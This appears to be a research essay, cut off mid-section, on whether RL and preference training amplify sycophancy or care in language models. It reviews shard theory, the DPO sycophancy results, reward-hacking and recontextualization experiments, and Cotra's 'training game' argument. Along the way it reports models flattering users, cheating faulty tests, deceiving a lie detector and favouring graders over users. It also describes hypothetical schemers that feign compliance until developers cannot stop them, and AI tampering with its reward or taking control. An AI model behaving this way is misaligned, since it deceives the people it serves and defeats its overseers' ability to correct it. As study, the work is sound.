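In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that OLMo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data, became more sycophantic during preference training. This stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The rate at which the model dropped a correct answer when a user objected rose from 12 to 32 per cent.

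Nothing visible in the data encouraged this increase. About 6 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers agreed with a stance in the prompt. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred one just 11 per cent of the time. The cause seems to have been which models wrote the answers. In about half the pairs, a large model wrote the preferred answer and a small one wrote the rejected answer, and the large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often. OLMo apparently picked up this difference from thousands of answers about other things. When Blank and colleagues trained on those pairs with the labels swapped, the rate fell to 0.6 per cent. Neither raters who didn't favour flattery nor a penalty on visible agreement would have prevented the increase.

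Other studies have found smaller or less consistent effects. *Don't Blame The Preferences* tested three open model families on three measures of sycophancy, and the preference stage raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The models' scores before that stage were already at least 92 per cent of their scores after it. One of the three was the same OLMo 3 model, whose score on a test of giving in to objections rose only from 60.5 to 63.8 per cent. That test used increasingly forceful rebuttals, some with invented reasons and citations, so the model had less room to get worse. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) tracked 30 lineages of models and found that post-training as a whole increased yielding in some and reduced it in others. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar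 and colleagues, 2026) found a more consistent change in five lineages. Base models mostly kept their answer when a user merely objected, and every later version dropped it more often. The theory allows for movement in both directions, depending on the tilt, but these results count against treating preference training as the main source of sycophancy in every model.

The theory also describes behaviour but not motive, since the formula contains only the old probabilities, the rewards and β. If raters reward warnings about withdrawal, training makes those warnings more common by the same rule, whether they come from concern for the woman or from a wish to satisfy the rater.

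## Does reinforcement learning create motives or amplify existing ones?

In theory, reward training only rescales the probabilities of answers a model already gives. Researchers use the word "sharpening" for the view that reinforcement learning mostly makes a base model's existing behaviours more frequent. If real training only rescales probabilities, any concern for people in a trained model, and any wish to please them, was already in the base model, and the rewards determine which becomes common. If training can do more, it might produce motives that no human author ever had.

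### Counting attempts

Most of the argument over sharpening concerns mathematics and code, and the main test is called pass@k. A model makes k independent attempts at a problem and passes if at least one is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of passing is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems in one attempt, while pass@256 measures whether it can solve them at all within 256 attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30 per cent of the time and another 1 per cent of the time, and training changes these rates to 90 per cent and zero. Average pass@1 rises from 15.5 to 45 per cent, but average pass@256 falls from 96 to 50 per cent, because the base model usually solves the second problem at least once in 256 attempts and the trained model never does.

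Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in practice. They compared base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 families, with versions trained by reinforcement learning on maths problems. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Results were similar for code and visual reasoning, although the starting models in those tests had already learned from example answers.

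A base model with hundreds of attempts might guess right, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind its correct answers to the hardest questions in a set of school maths problems. The base model had solved 25 of these questions, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained a sound derivation. In the same study, a model trained on a stronger model's worked solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts, so the test can detect abilities that training adds. The crossover still appears in newer models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points and lowered its pass@64 from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent.

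### How one style crowds out the rest

Pass@k counts solved problems without recording how the model solved them. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, could also track the method because they trained small models from scratch on data they had chosen. The data included three collections of worked maths problems with recognisable formats. The solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are short programs, with a different style in each collection, while those in OpenMathInstruct2 are in prose. After pre-training, the models used a mix of these formats. Zhao and colleagues then rewarded correct answers regardless of format, and within one pass through the training problems, a model typically came to use one format almost exclusively.

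The format that dominated after reinforcement learning was usually the one in which the base model had been most accurate, but there were exceptions. One base model wrote 62 per cent of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28 per cent in the TinyGSM style, and reinforcement learning converted it to TinyGSM. Another, trained on twice as much OpenMathInstruct1 data, started with a similar mix and was also more accurate in the TinyGSM style, but it converted to OpenMathInstruct1 and ended up less accurate than the first model. The outcome also varied with model size. Models with 150 million parameters mostly ended up using TinyGSM, while those with a billion tended to end up using prose.

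This is a bigger change than the reweighting formula predicts. A correct answer earns the same reward in any format, so the formula would not change the proportions among correct answers to a given problem. In real training, one format crowded out others that also earned reward. A stronger penalty for moving away from the base model preserved some of the prose answers with little loss of accuracy.

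Training can also preserve several strategies and teach the model when to use each. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found this in *Select and Improve*, using arithmetic puzzles written in invented symbols. Some puzzles asked for the result of a series of operations, which is easiest to find by working forwards. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, which is easiest to find by working backwards. The researchers taught one model to work forwards, one to work backwards and one to do either at random. After reinforcement learning on longer puzzles, the first two levelled off at about 60 and 50 per cent accuracy. The third reached at least 95 per cent, mainly by learning which strategy suited which puzzle. None of the models developed a new strategy.

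### New abilities from old parts

The strict version of the sharpening view, that reinforcement learning never adds an ability, is now hard to defend. *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) was an early challenge to it, arguing that prolonged training can let a model solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. In an ordinary language model, it is hard to tell whether such a solution was absent before training or only very rare. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) addressed this problem by inventing a puzzle and controlling everything the model had seen of it.

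The puzzle is to reduce a string of letters to a single letter by fixed rules. If "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", then "bae" reduces to "bc" and then to "a". Pre-training covered only single steps. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for reaching the right final letter, under a length limit that made many puzzles impossible to solve one step at a time. At the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 puzzles in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, the model solved puzzles at those levels within 16 attempts. It could do this because it had learned to merge steps, such as going straight from "bae" to "a", and to reuse these shortcuts.

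Abdulsalam and colleagues got a similar result when they trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logic circuits. They first taught it to remove one element at a time. On four sets of 40 circuits that were too long for this method, it rarely succeeded even with 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits in the four sets within 16 attempts. But the new procedures depended on pre-training. In the letter puzzle, models whose pre-training data seldom showed several reductions in a row never reliably developed shortcuts, even when their data contained single reductions as often as the data of models that did.

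Training seems to combine old skills more readily on some tasks than on others. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained on two mathematical skills separately usually failed at problems that needed both. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on a number puzzle could solve versions whose solutions had a structure absent from their training.

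Reinforcement learning can also take a model beyond its base model on long tasks. A model that takes the right step 90 per cent of the time will get through fifty steps without a mistake only about once in 200 runs, so a model may almost never complete a long sequence even when every step in it is ordinary. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models to act over many turns, and these models stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew. Their individual actions were no better on average. When both models faced the same situation, the trained one chose the better action in 46.8 per cent of cases on a coding task and 42.8 per cent in a grid game, but straight after a mistake it chose better about two thirds of the time. *KARL* (2026) also reports that a trained agent's best result in two attempts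 beat its base model's best in sixteen, but sixteen attempts is few compared with the numbers at which base models overtook trained ones in the maths tests.

Through amplification alone, a behaviour that is very rare in a base model can become one of the trained model's main behaviours. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a small model began with about a 0.5 per cent chance of producing the target behaviour. Rewarding only complete success taught it nothing, but rewarding partial progress raised the rate to nearly 50 per cent.

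### Do base models already flatter?

If sharpening also describes conversation, base models should be able to flatter. Whether they do so by default has been in dispute since Perez and colleagues published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). In their tests, a user introduced herself, gave an opinion and asked whether the assistant shared it. Anthropic's larger models strongly tended to agree, about as much before RLHF as after it.

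The blogger nostalgebraist found this startling, because nothing in the prompt would lead a base model to expect the assistant to be a flatterer. In *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023), nostalgebraist ran one of the same tests on OpenAI's models. Two base models, davinci and davinci-002, gave the agreeing answer average probabilities of 53.7 and 53.5 per cent, where 50 would mean no preference. Larger base models were no more sycophantic than smaller ones, but two models that OpenAI had trained further, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were clearly sycophantic. One of the original paper's authors suggested that the two analyses had used different statistics. Nostalgebraist repeated the test with the paper's statistic, and later with its exact prompt wording, and the results barely changed.

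Newer measurements show some deference in base models, but not much. Yao and colleagues added a suggested answer before multiple-choice questions and measured how far it shifted the model's probabilities. Every base model moved towards the suggestion, and moved further when it came from a professor than from a stranger who was usually wrong. Post-training mostly kept this ranking of sources and, in three of the five model families, made the differences much larger. But part of the effect is not deference, because merely mentioning that B was one of the options had at least half the effect of a professor endorsing B.

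Yao and colleagues think earlier studies disagreed because some measured this deference, which comes from pre-training, and others measured giving in to objections, which comes from post-training. The distinction is useful, but it can't explain why Perez and nostalgebraist disagree, because both tested agreement with an opinion in the prompt. A difference between their base models is a more likely explanation.

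Huang and Cai show how much base models can differ. They wrote a moral verdict into the assistant's side of a conversation and measured how much more often the model reversed it after the user disagreed than after a neutral remark. For OLMo-3 7B, the difference rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps, just after its developers began to include instructions and responses in the pre-training data. K2-Horizon showed the effect from the first checkpoint they measured. Apertus showed little of it until it was trained on example answers after pre-training, even though its pre-training data also contained some instruction-style text, so such text can't be the whole explanation. Still, a modern base model may have learned some of its flattery from older assistants as well as from people.

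Huang and Cai also looked at which questions a model yielded on. For models that learned from example answers and then from preferences, the base model's pattern predicted little of the final model's. It predicted considerably more for five OLMo models that went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning. This fits the sharpening view and suggests that imitating example answers can change a model's character more than reward does.

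### From strategies to motives

A base model does not need a thousand attempts to produce either reply to the woman with the antidepressant, because human writing contains many examples of friends saying "you've got this" and of friends saying "ring your doctor first". Both behaviours are common before reinforcement learning starts, so sharpening is a better default assumption for this kind of conduct than for mathematics. It is harder to say what happens to the motives behind these behaviours.

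In a simplified example, a base model's replies come from two characters, one who cares about the user and one who wants to be liked, and the caring one writes 75 per cent of them. On ordinary requests, such as converting a recipe, both receive the same reward, so the formula does not change their shares however long training lasts. The shares change only in conflict cases, where the two receive different rewards. If the flattering reply scores 0.5 higher there, training at β = 4 cuts the caring character's share of those replies from 75 to 29 per cent. Because one network handles every request, the change may spread to requests where nobody rewarded flattery. A few badly judged conflict cases could then outweigh many ordinary ones, and well-judged cases could have the opposite effect.

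Zhao's experiments give reason not to rely on this arithmetic. One format displaced others that earned the same reward, and small changes in the pre-training data altered which format became dominant. If motives compete in a similar way, a model could lose its care for people while training on recipes, even if no one rewarded flattery. It could also lose the wish to be liked. The puzzles with two strategies suggest that both motives could survive and guide the model in different situations. A model might warn the patient when her message resembles the ones that careful raters grade and cheer her on when it resembles the ones that users grade.

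Marks and colleagues apply the sharpening idea to character, arguing that training on a response makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. They cite experiments in which models trained to write insecure code began to express a desire to harm people. The same code did not have this effect when the prompts in the training data explicitly asked for it to be insecure, so training on the same behaviour can produce different traits. By the same reasoning, rewarding a warning about antidepressants might strengthen a concerned character, or a nervous one who wants to avoid blame. However, these experiments trained models on example answers, and training with rewards may work differently. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its character explains.

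Reinforcement learning might also build a motive the way it built shortcuts in the letter puzzle. A base model has learned about students who write for the examiner and something about how companies grade AI systems. Long training could combine these into a habit of working out what the grader will reward on every task, more consistently than any human flatterer could. None of the experiments on reasoning shows this happening, and pass@k could not detect it, because the program that checks the answers cannot check the motive behind them.

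Training may have to build care too. A base model can easily write a single kind reply, but care has to last through months of conversation and survive mistakes. This resembles the long tasks that Zhu's agents learned to complete, where each step was ordinary but the base model usually couldn't complete the whole sequence. Those agents learned from a program that checked whether the entire task had succeeded. An assistant trained on ratings of individual replies gets no such signal about how months of conversation went overall.

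## Can rewarding helpful acts strengthen the care behind them?

A rating doesn't show why a model wrote a reply, but the update that follows still changes the model. If the update strengthens whatever led to the reply, rewarding a kind and careful answer could strengthen concern for the person who asked. The best-developed version of this idea is shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, mainly to explain where human values come from.

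According to shard theory, values are influences on decisions, called shards, that are built up by past rewards and active only in certain contexts. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Berkeley research centre where Turner was then working, gives the example of a friend's smile. Seeing the smile activates a person's reward circuitry. Through a process called credit assignment, the brain then picks out the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke, and makes them more likely in similar situations. After enough smiles the person has a friendship shard, though she may never have thought about reward.

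Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) applies the same reasoning to AI. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot does this, its internal computations are mostly about rubbish and bins, so the button strengthens those computations. If the robot later learns what the button does, Turner sees no reason why it should try to seize the button, since it has never been rewarded for choosing an action to get the button pressed. He expects trained agents to value things that accompanied reward in the past, and to care about reward itself only weakly, if at all.

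He counts an agent as wanting reward if it would reliably choose reward without the task over the task without reward. An assistant that wanted approval in this sense would rather get a thumbs-up from a patient who then relapses than a complaint from one who stays well.

### What reward does to the network

The simplest policy-gradient method, called REINFORCE, updates a model like this:

new θ = old θ + η × (R − b) × ∇ log π(y|x)

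Here θ is the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and π(y|x) is the probability that it gives response y to prompt x. The last term, the gradient, is the direction to move the parameters to make this response more likely. R is the reward, b is a baseline such as the average reward for that prompt, and η sets the size of the step. Developers train language models with methods such as PPO and GRPO, which add limits and refinements to this rule.

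The reward enters the update rule only as a multiplier. If a response's reward is two points above the baseline, the parameters move in the same direction as they would for one point above, but twice as far. If the reward is below the baseline, they move in the opposite direction. The model never receives the reward as an input, and the rule doesn't require the model to have a concept of reward or approval, let alone to want either.

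The formula for the optimal policy, with its factor of e^(βr), gives only the probabilities at which training would eventually settle. The gradient at each step also depends on the network's current state. Two models that give the same answers with the same probabilities can still change differently when given the same reward, if they arrive at those answers differently.

### Two routes to the same warning

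A toy model shows how this could work for the woman who wants to stop her antidepressant. Suppose the chance that the assistant warns her depends on two internal signals:

P(warn) = σ(w₁ × concern + w₂ × guess)

The first signal is 1 when the model registers a danger to her health. The second is 1 when it guesses that the rater would reward a warning, −1 when it guesses that the rater would reward cheering, and 0 when it has no rater in mind. The weights w₁ and w₂ determine how much each signal counts. When a warning earns a reward above the baseline, the update adds to each weight

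η × (R − b) × (1 − P) × the value of its signal

The same reward for the same words strengthens care if only concern was active, because only w₁ grows, but it strengthens approval-seeking if only the guess was active, because only w₂ grows. This is why shard theorists pay so much attention to the reasons for a rewarded act.

The mixed case is less reassuring because when both signals are 1, both weights grow by the same amount, even if one signal had no influence on the decision. Suppose w₁ starts at 1 and w₂ at 0, so the model thinks of the rater in passing but warns her purely out of concern. Training then continues until w₁ reaches 3. The table gives the chance of a warning in three situations that are dangerous to her.

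| Situation | Before training | Trained with only concern active | Trained with both active |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rater would reward a warning | 73% | 95% | 99% |
| Nobody is watching | 73% | 95% | 95% |
| The rater would reward cheering | 73% | 95% | 73% |

Training strengthened care in both cases, and a model that is sure nobody is watching now warns her more often than it did before training. But in the right-hand column, training also turned an idle thought about the rater into a motive. In the conflict case, this new motive cancels the whole gain.

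The same rule can also weaken care. If the woman gives "You've got this!" a thumbs-up when the model's concern was active and favored a different reply, the update lowers w₁. If the model never registered the danger, w₁ doesn't change. So a mistaken reward damages care most when the model did care but something else outweighed its concern.

Turner's essay originally made a stronger claim, that policy-gradient rewards reinforce the computations that came before them. In November 2022 he withdrew this as untrue in general and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. The idle signal in the toy model shows one way the original claim fails, because the update strengthens whatever could have helped produce the answer, whether or not it did. The overview *Shard Theory* describes something similar in infants. When a baby gets a lollipop into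 his mouth, his brain may credit nearly everything that was active in the previous half minute, including random twitches. Most of the accidental associations fade, because the twitches are just as likely to come before a disappointment. An accurate guess about what a rater wants wouldn't fade this way.

### Cheating learned from honest answers

Real networks have no signals labelled "concern", but researchers can change the reasoning that precedes an answer while keeping the answer good, as Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) did in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems and test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct program would fail that test, so the only way to pass them all was to cheat by adding a special exception for the faulty case.

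The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if it had to make such exceptions, and it cheated 28 per cent of the time. They sampled ten answers per problem, used an AI judge and manual checks to discard the cheats, and kept 146 honest solutions. Then they deleted the instruction to cheat and trained the model on those solutions as if it had written them without it. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated significantly more often than before. When the researchers left the instruction in place during training, the same honest solutions made the model cheat less.

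The likely explanation is the reasoning the model wrote before each program. In half of these passages the model mentioned the tests, in 32 per cent it said it intended to pass them, and in 20 per cent it identified a faulty one. In one case, the task was to find the smallest of three numbers, and a test wrongly gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model noticed the error, considered adding a workaround, and then wrote the correct program. Training on this response rewarded the honest program but also taught the model to think about workarounds when nobody had suggested them.

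A model can also absorb traits from another model's output without any visible sign of them in the text, usually when the two share a base model. To test whether this explained the whole effect, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. Cheating rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which cheated a lot to begin with, but in every model it ended higher than after training with the instruction left in. Hidden transfer therefore can't account for the whole effect. The results for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini also suggest that the effect is limited in models that already think about cheating all the time, because more such thoughts add little and the honest endings may teach the model to cheat less.

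Turner took the result as a success for his view of reward, but the result is narrow. The experiment covers one kind of coding task, and the training used imitation of selected answers instead of the reward formula, although imitating an answer pushes the parameters in the same direction as rewarding it. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner also think this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models cheat.

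*RL generalization is controlled by why the policy took an action*, a published reply, raises a more basic objection by separating two claims. The first is that the reasoning a model writes out affects what it learns from a reward. The second is that the hidden computations behind its words do. The experiment supports the first claim, because the written reasoning was part of the text the model was trained to produce. Shard theory depends on the second, but the gradient favours the easiest way of making the same words more likely, which may not be how the model originally arrived at them. Its author still thinks the second claim is largely true. Several readers suggested an obvious next test, which is to train on the programs alone, with the reasoning removed. If cheating still rose, the hidden computations would be the likely cause.

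In the antidepressant case, if the assistant writes "she could be in danger" before it warns her, rewarding the whole text will very probably make such thoughts more common. If it warns her without writing any reasoning, the argument that the reward strengthens care depends on the second claim.

### Changing the prompt between writing and training

In the experiment, the model wrote its answers under an instruction to cheat but was trained on them without that instruction. Doing the reverse should make a model behave better than its rewards encourage. Azarbal, Gillioz, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*. In recontextualization, the model writes its answers under a prompt that discourages some fault, and the usual reward function scores them. The model is then trained as if it had written those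 answers under a prompt that permits or requests the fault. If the model behaved well, it learns to do so even when it has permission to misbehave. Any misbehavior that still earned a high score is learned as a response to prompts that permit or request it.

In one experiment, each request came with an easily gamed measure of quality, such as a count of keywords. GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 answers to each request, and the researchers trained it on the answers that scored best on that measure. Ordinary training made the model game such measures more, while recontextualized training made it game them less than it had at the start. The prompts for writing and training had to differ, because using the same prompt for both increased gaming even when that prompt discouraged it. A general invitation to overfit the evaluation criteria also worked better than naming the specific trick, which is encouraging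 for developers who don't know exactly how their rewards are flawed.

In a second experiment, which was closer to conversation, Llama-3.1-8B wrote emails that could be truthful or deceptive, and a lie detector that caught 70 per cent of lies helped to set the rewards. In the data used to train the reward model, a truthful email scored 1, a detected lie −1 and an undetected lie 2. A random lie would therefore average −0.1, worse than the truth, but a lie that the detector missed scored highest. After about 300 steps of reinforcement learning, recontextualized models deceived less than ordinarily trained ones and scored higher on a version of the reward that gave nothing for deception. Keeping the model closer to its starting point could also prevent the deception, but the model then learned less of everything else.

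With a better detector, which caught 95 per cent of lies, recontextualized training was unnecessary. Ordinary training cut deception from 11.2 to 4.4 per cent, and recontextualized training cut it to 6.0. That difference could be due to chance, though the recontextualized model also earned somewhat less reward. Some recontextualized models also became slightly worse at following instructions, which is unsurprising because they were trained on answers that didn't do what the prompt asked.

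The version presented at ICML in 2026 also reports that recontextualization kept models from becoming sycophantic and from learning to overwrite the function that evaluates their code. Developers who suspected that raters were too fond of "You've got this!" could have the model answer the woman under an instruction to put her long-term health first, then train on the answer as though the instruction had been to tell her whatever she wanted to hear. Each rewarded warning would then train the model to warn her despite that instruction, even if the raters kept making the same mistakes.

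These results show that a flawed reward doesn't determine what a model learns from it, but they are less informative about care. An instruction to consider her health might bring out concern for her or obedience to whoever wrote the instruction, and training would strengthen either one. The method could also backfire when a model flatters her despite the instruction, because the model's reasoning may then include a decision to ignore it.

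Anthropic trained two copies of a model on documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences. One set attributed them to valuing affordability, and the other to a liking for American things. Anthropic then trained both copies on the same examples of those preferences, and each copy extended them to other choices according to the value in its documents. In separate work on Claude's conduct, Anthropic found that demonstrations of good behaviour were often not enough, and that teaching the model to explain why some actions were better than others worked better. Neither study tested reward, but the reasons a model learns beforehand may also affect what it learns from being rewarded for a warning about medicine.

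### Are there separate motives to strengthen?

In the toy model, concern and the guess about the rater each have their own weight. A real network may not separate them so cleanly. *Shard Theory* describes shards as circuits within a network that may or may not share parts with one another. Caring about the woman and wanting to please her both depend on reading her mood and predicting how she will react to an answer. Rewarding a tactful warning would strengthen these shared abilities, which are as useful for flattery as for care.

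Shard theory is also vague. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, a largely sympathetic appraisal, accepts that reinforcement learning strengthens computations that led to reward in the past. But if that is all a shard is, almost any trained network has shards, and according to the appraisal it is hard to derive falsifiable predictions about such networks. It adds that Turner himself has said that calling the idea a theory may have been a mistake. Even the overview says shard theory will probably not succeed, and presents it as a research programme whose rivals also have little support.

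Rewarding helpful acts can strengthen care only if a model's reasons for an act affect what it learns from the reward, and if those reasons are at least sometimes good. Neither condition requires neat shards, and the cheating experiment worked without anyone locating a cheating circuit.

If separable motives do exist, the theory has an encouraging consequence, because a strong enough motive could lead its holder to avoid situations that would weaken it. The overview gives the example of someone who turns down an offer from a top law school because she dislikes her own egotism and expects the school to strengthen it and weaken her other values. A caring model might likewise avoid exchanges that reward flattery. But an assistant in training doesn't choose its prompts or raters, so it has far less control than she does over what shapes it.

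### Tampering and planning

Turner's argument is about what a trained model wants, but a model could end up tampering with its own reward, which researchers call wireheading, without wanting reward itself. A sufficiently capable system might be able to reach the sensors, the scoring program and the place where the computer stores the score. Some possible policies would alter the stored score and so outscore any policy that did the task. A training method that explored widely enough would find such a policy and keep it. Whether this happens depends on how widely the method explores and how easy the tampering is, which Turner's argument doesn't address.

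Turner replies that no practical training method explores like that. The button can't change a robot that never presses it, and an agent that tried everything once would soon destroy itself. He also thinks an intelligent agent would avoid the button for the reason most people avoid heroin. A robot that cares about tidying up can foresee that pressing the button would make it stop caring about that. This second reply works only once the robot can foresee the change, so Turner advises keeping the button out of its reach until then.

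*Disentangling Shard Theory* outlines how wireheading might still happen. The agent would need a strong built-in drive to explore, an understanding of how its training works, curiosity about what would happen if it set its own reward to a high value, and the power to do so. That curiosity would also have to suppress the agent's thought that its goals would change. These are among eight conditions that must all hold, and the paper describes the outcome as only plausible.

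For a chat assistant, the nearest equivalent is teaching the woman over months to resent caution. Rating single replies gives little direct reward for this, because the higher scores come long after the replies that changed her attitude. Developers would remove that protection if they rewarded satisfaction over a whole relationship.

In 2023 Turner added a note that his essay concerns only model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the agent's tendencies directly. Model-based agents choose actions by predicting what they will lead to. *Disentangling Shard Theory* cites MuZero and EfficientZero, game-playing programs that search for moves with a high predicted value. Such an agent comes much closer to having reward as its target, because it uses predicted reward to decide.

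PPO, one of the methods used on language models, is on the model-free side, so Turner's argument covers much of their training. But the boundary is not always clear. With best-of-N selection, the system as a whole chooses for predicted approval, regardless of what happens inside the language model itself. A model that reasons in writing can also predict approval itself. It may write that a careful grader would probably want a mention of withdrawal symptoms, and warn her for that reason. A model-free update would strengthen that reasoning like any other.

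### Was care there to be strengthened?

If a model never acts from concern, rewarding its helpful acts can't strengthen concern. In his essay, Turner asks why a young agent would begin by thinking about reward any more than about the colour of the walls around it. This is a fair point about an agent that starts from random parameters, which has no more reason to start with one thought than the other. But a language model has read about raters, reward models and chatbots that flatter before it earns its first reward, so it may well start by thinking about reward. Turner had not analysed the effect of pre-training when he wrote the essay. In 2025 he accepted that pre-training makes such thoughts possible early in reward training and added that RLHF may well reinforce them, though he still thinks the question should be settled by experiments.

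Pre-training also supports the view that rewarding helpful acts can strengthen care. The robot has to develop any concern for people from nothing, while a language model starts with many examples of it. Whether the assistant is thinking about the person or about approval when it writes a good answer presumably varies with the prompt. For example, a frightened message late at night resembles writing in which people worry about each other, while a programming exercise with an automatic marker resembles an exam.

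The least encouraging evidence comes from training of the second kind. Højmark and colleagues examined successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. They gave copies of each version opposite beliefs about what graders reward. Later versions were more likely to do what they believed the grader wanted, even when users or developers wanted something else. Preferences between other authorities changed much less. In a test where finishing a task meant breaking a promise, beliefs about what the grader rewarded also affected the late version's honesty far more than the early version's. So at least one long course of training strengthened attention to the grader, as we would expect from the toy model if guesses about the grader were active when the model earned its rewards. Such tasks involve little concern for a person,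 so the result doesn't settle what happens when the rewarded act is a warning to a patient.

Developers could try to make training more likely to strengthen care by rewarding good reasons as well as good answers, which Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner suggest might be necessary. But developers can reward only the reasons a model writes down. Training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can teach it to leave out bad reasons while still acting on them. Rewarding a model for writing that it is worried about a user will make it write that more often, but may or may not make it more worried.

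## Why might training favour approval-seeking over care?

Shard theorists predict a model's motives from whatever led it to take the actions that earned reward. Another approach is to compare how much reward each possible motive would earn over all of training, and to expect the model to end up with the one that would earn the most. Ajeya Cotra took this approach in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), and argued that the resulting motive would be a form of approval-seeking. Her argument was about AI systems able to do scientific research on their own, but most of its steps also apply to a chat assistant.

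### Playing the training game

Cotra imagines a company that trains a model called Alex on a wide range of tasks, with people's judgments supplying much of the reward. Her argument has four premises:

1. Alex is capable enough to understand how its training works, including what its graders know, want and tend to overlook.
2. Graders make systematic errors, so a false or manipulative answer sometimes earns more than an honest one.
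3. A model that recognises those occasions and exploits them, while behaving well on all the others, earns more in total than a model that is always honest.
4. Training moves a model towards whatever earns more reward.

She concludes that training will push Alex to look as good as possible to its graders, and to disregard what they intended whenever that gets it more reward. She calls this "playing the training game". *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a similar idea called "situationally-aware reward hacking".

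To illustrate the first premise, Cotra compares Alex to a law firm associate who knows that drinking with colleagues after work affects who makes partner. The language models of 2022 knew too little about their own situation to reason this way, but some later ones know enough to act on it. Højmark and colleagues asked a late version of o3, from the training run without safety training, for a random odd number. They attached data describing a fake grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should produce an even number and answered 4.

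To illustrate the second premise, she imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. Alex would have received more reward for hiding what it had worked out about the planets than for reporting it. Today's raters also make errors, including a modest preference for answers that agree with them.

Better graders would make fewer errors, but Cotra doubts that they would make none. She considers a chain in which twelve-year-olds judge how honest Alex, her hypothetical model, is with nine-year-olds, fifteen-year-olds judge how honest it is with twelve-year-olds, and so on, in the hope that Alex learns always to expect a wiser judge. Alex would realise that the chain has to end somewhere and would tailor its answers to the last judges. Honesty would earn less reward than approval-seeking as long as Alex could find one error worth exploiting, and only the same reward if there were none.

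Cotra expects ordinary safety training to remove most everyday faults, including the promotion of self-harm. Alex would learn that careful graders want it to warn a woman who is giving up her antidepressant, and it would warn her. Cotra worries about what the same motive would lead to once many copies of Alex are doing research that people can no longer follow. The surest way to keep rewards high may then be to seize control of the rewards. She thinks a takeover is more likely than not if companies race ahead, if this kind of training is enough to produce such powerful systems, and if companies take only the obvious precautions. She adopted those assumptions to make the danger clear and didn't claim that they would all hold.

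### Saints, sycophants and schemers

A year earlier, in a guest post on the blog Cold Takes, Cotra had used an analogy to describe three kinds of model that could all do well in training. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, judging candidates only by how they behave in tests the child designs. Some candidates are saints, who want to help. Others are sycophants, who do whatever makes the child happy for now or satisfies the letter of the instructions. The rest are schemers, who want the company for their own purposes and will please the child until they have it.

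Cotra calls a model a saint if it acts from care, a sycophant if it seeks approval for its own sake, and a schemer if it seeks approval as a means to something else. A sycophant in this sense need not flatter anyone if the grader is strict.

Her example of a schemer is a model that designs drugs. Early in training, learning more physics and chemistry nearly always leads to better drugs, so the model becomes curious about both. Later it understands that its developers would train away this curiosity if it interfered with the work. So it designs drugs exactly as they want until they can no longer stop it, and then pursues physics.

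### Which motives survive selection?

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris put these possibilities into one framework in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). They treat a model's behaviour as the result of many cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the model that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence to the extent that it causes behaviour that leads training to strengthen it. A motive is a pattern that favours actions predicted to bring about some outcome, which can be as simple as having a closing bracket after every opening one.

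To see which motives training favours, they draw a graph of causes and effects. For a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score, its main line runs:

action → tests passed and reward model's score → reward → influence in the released model → long-term effects

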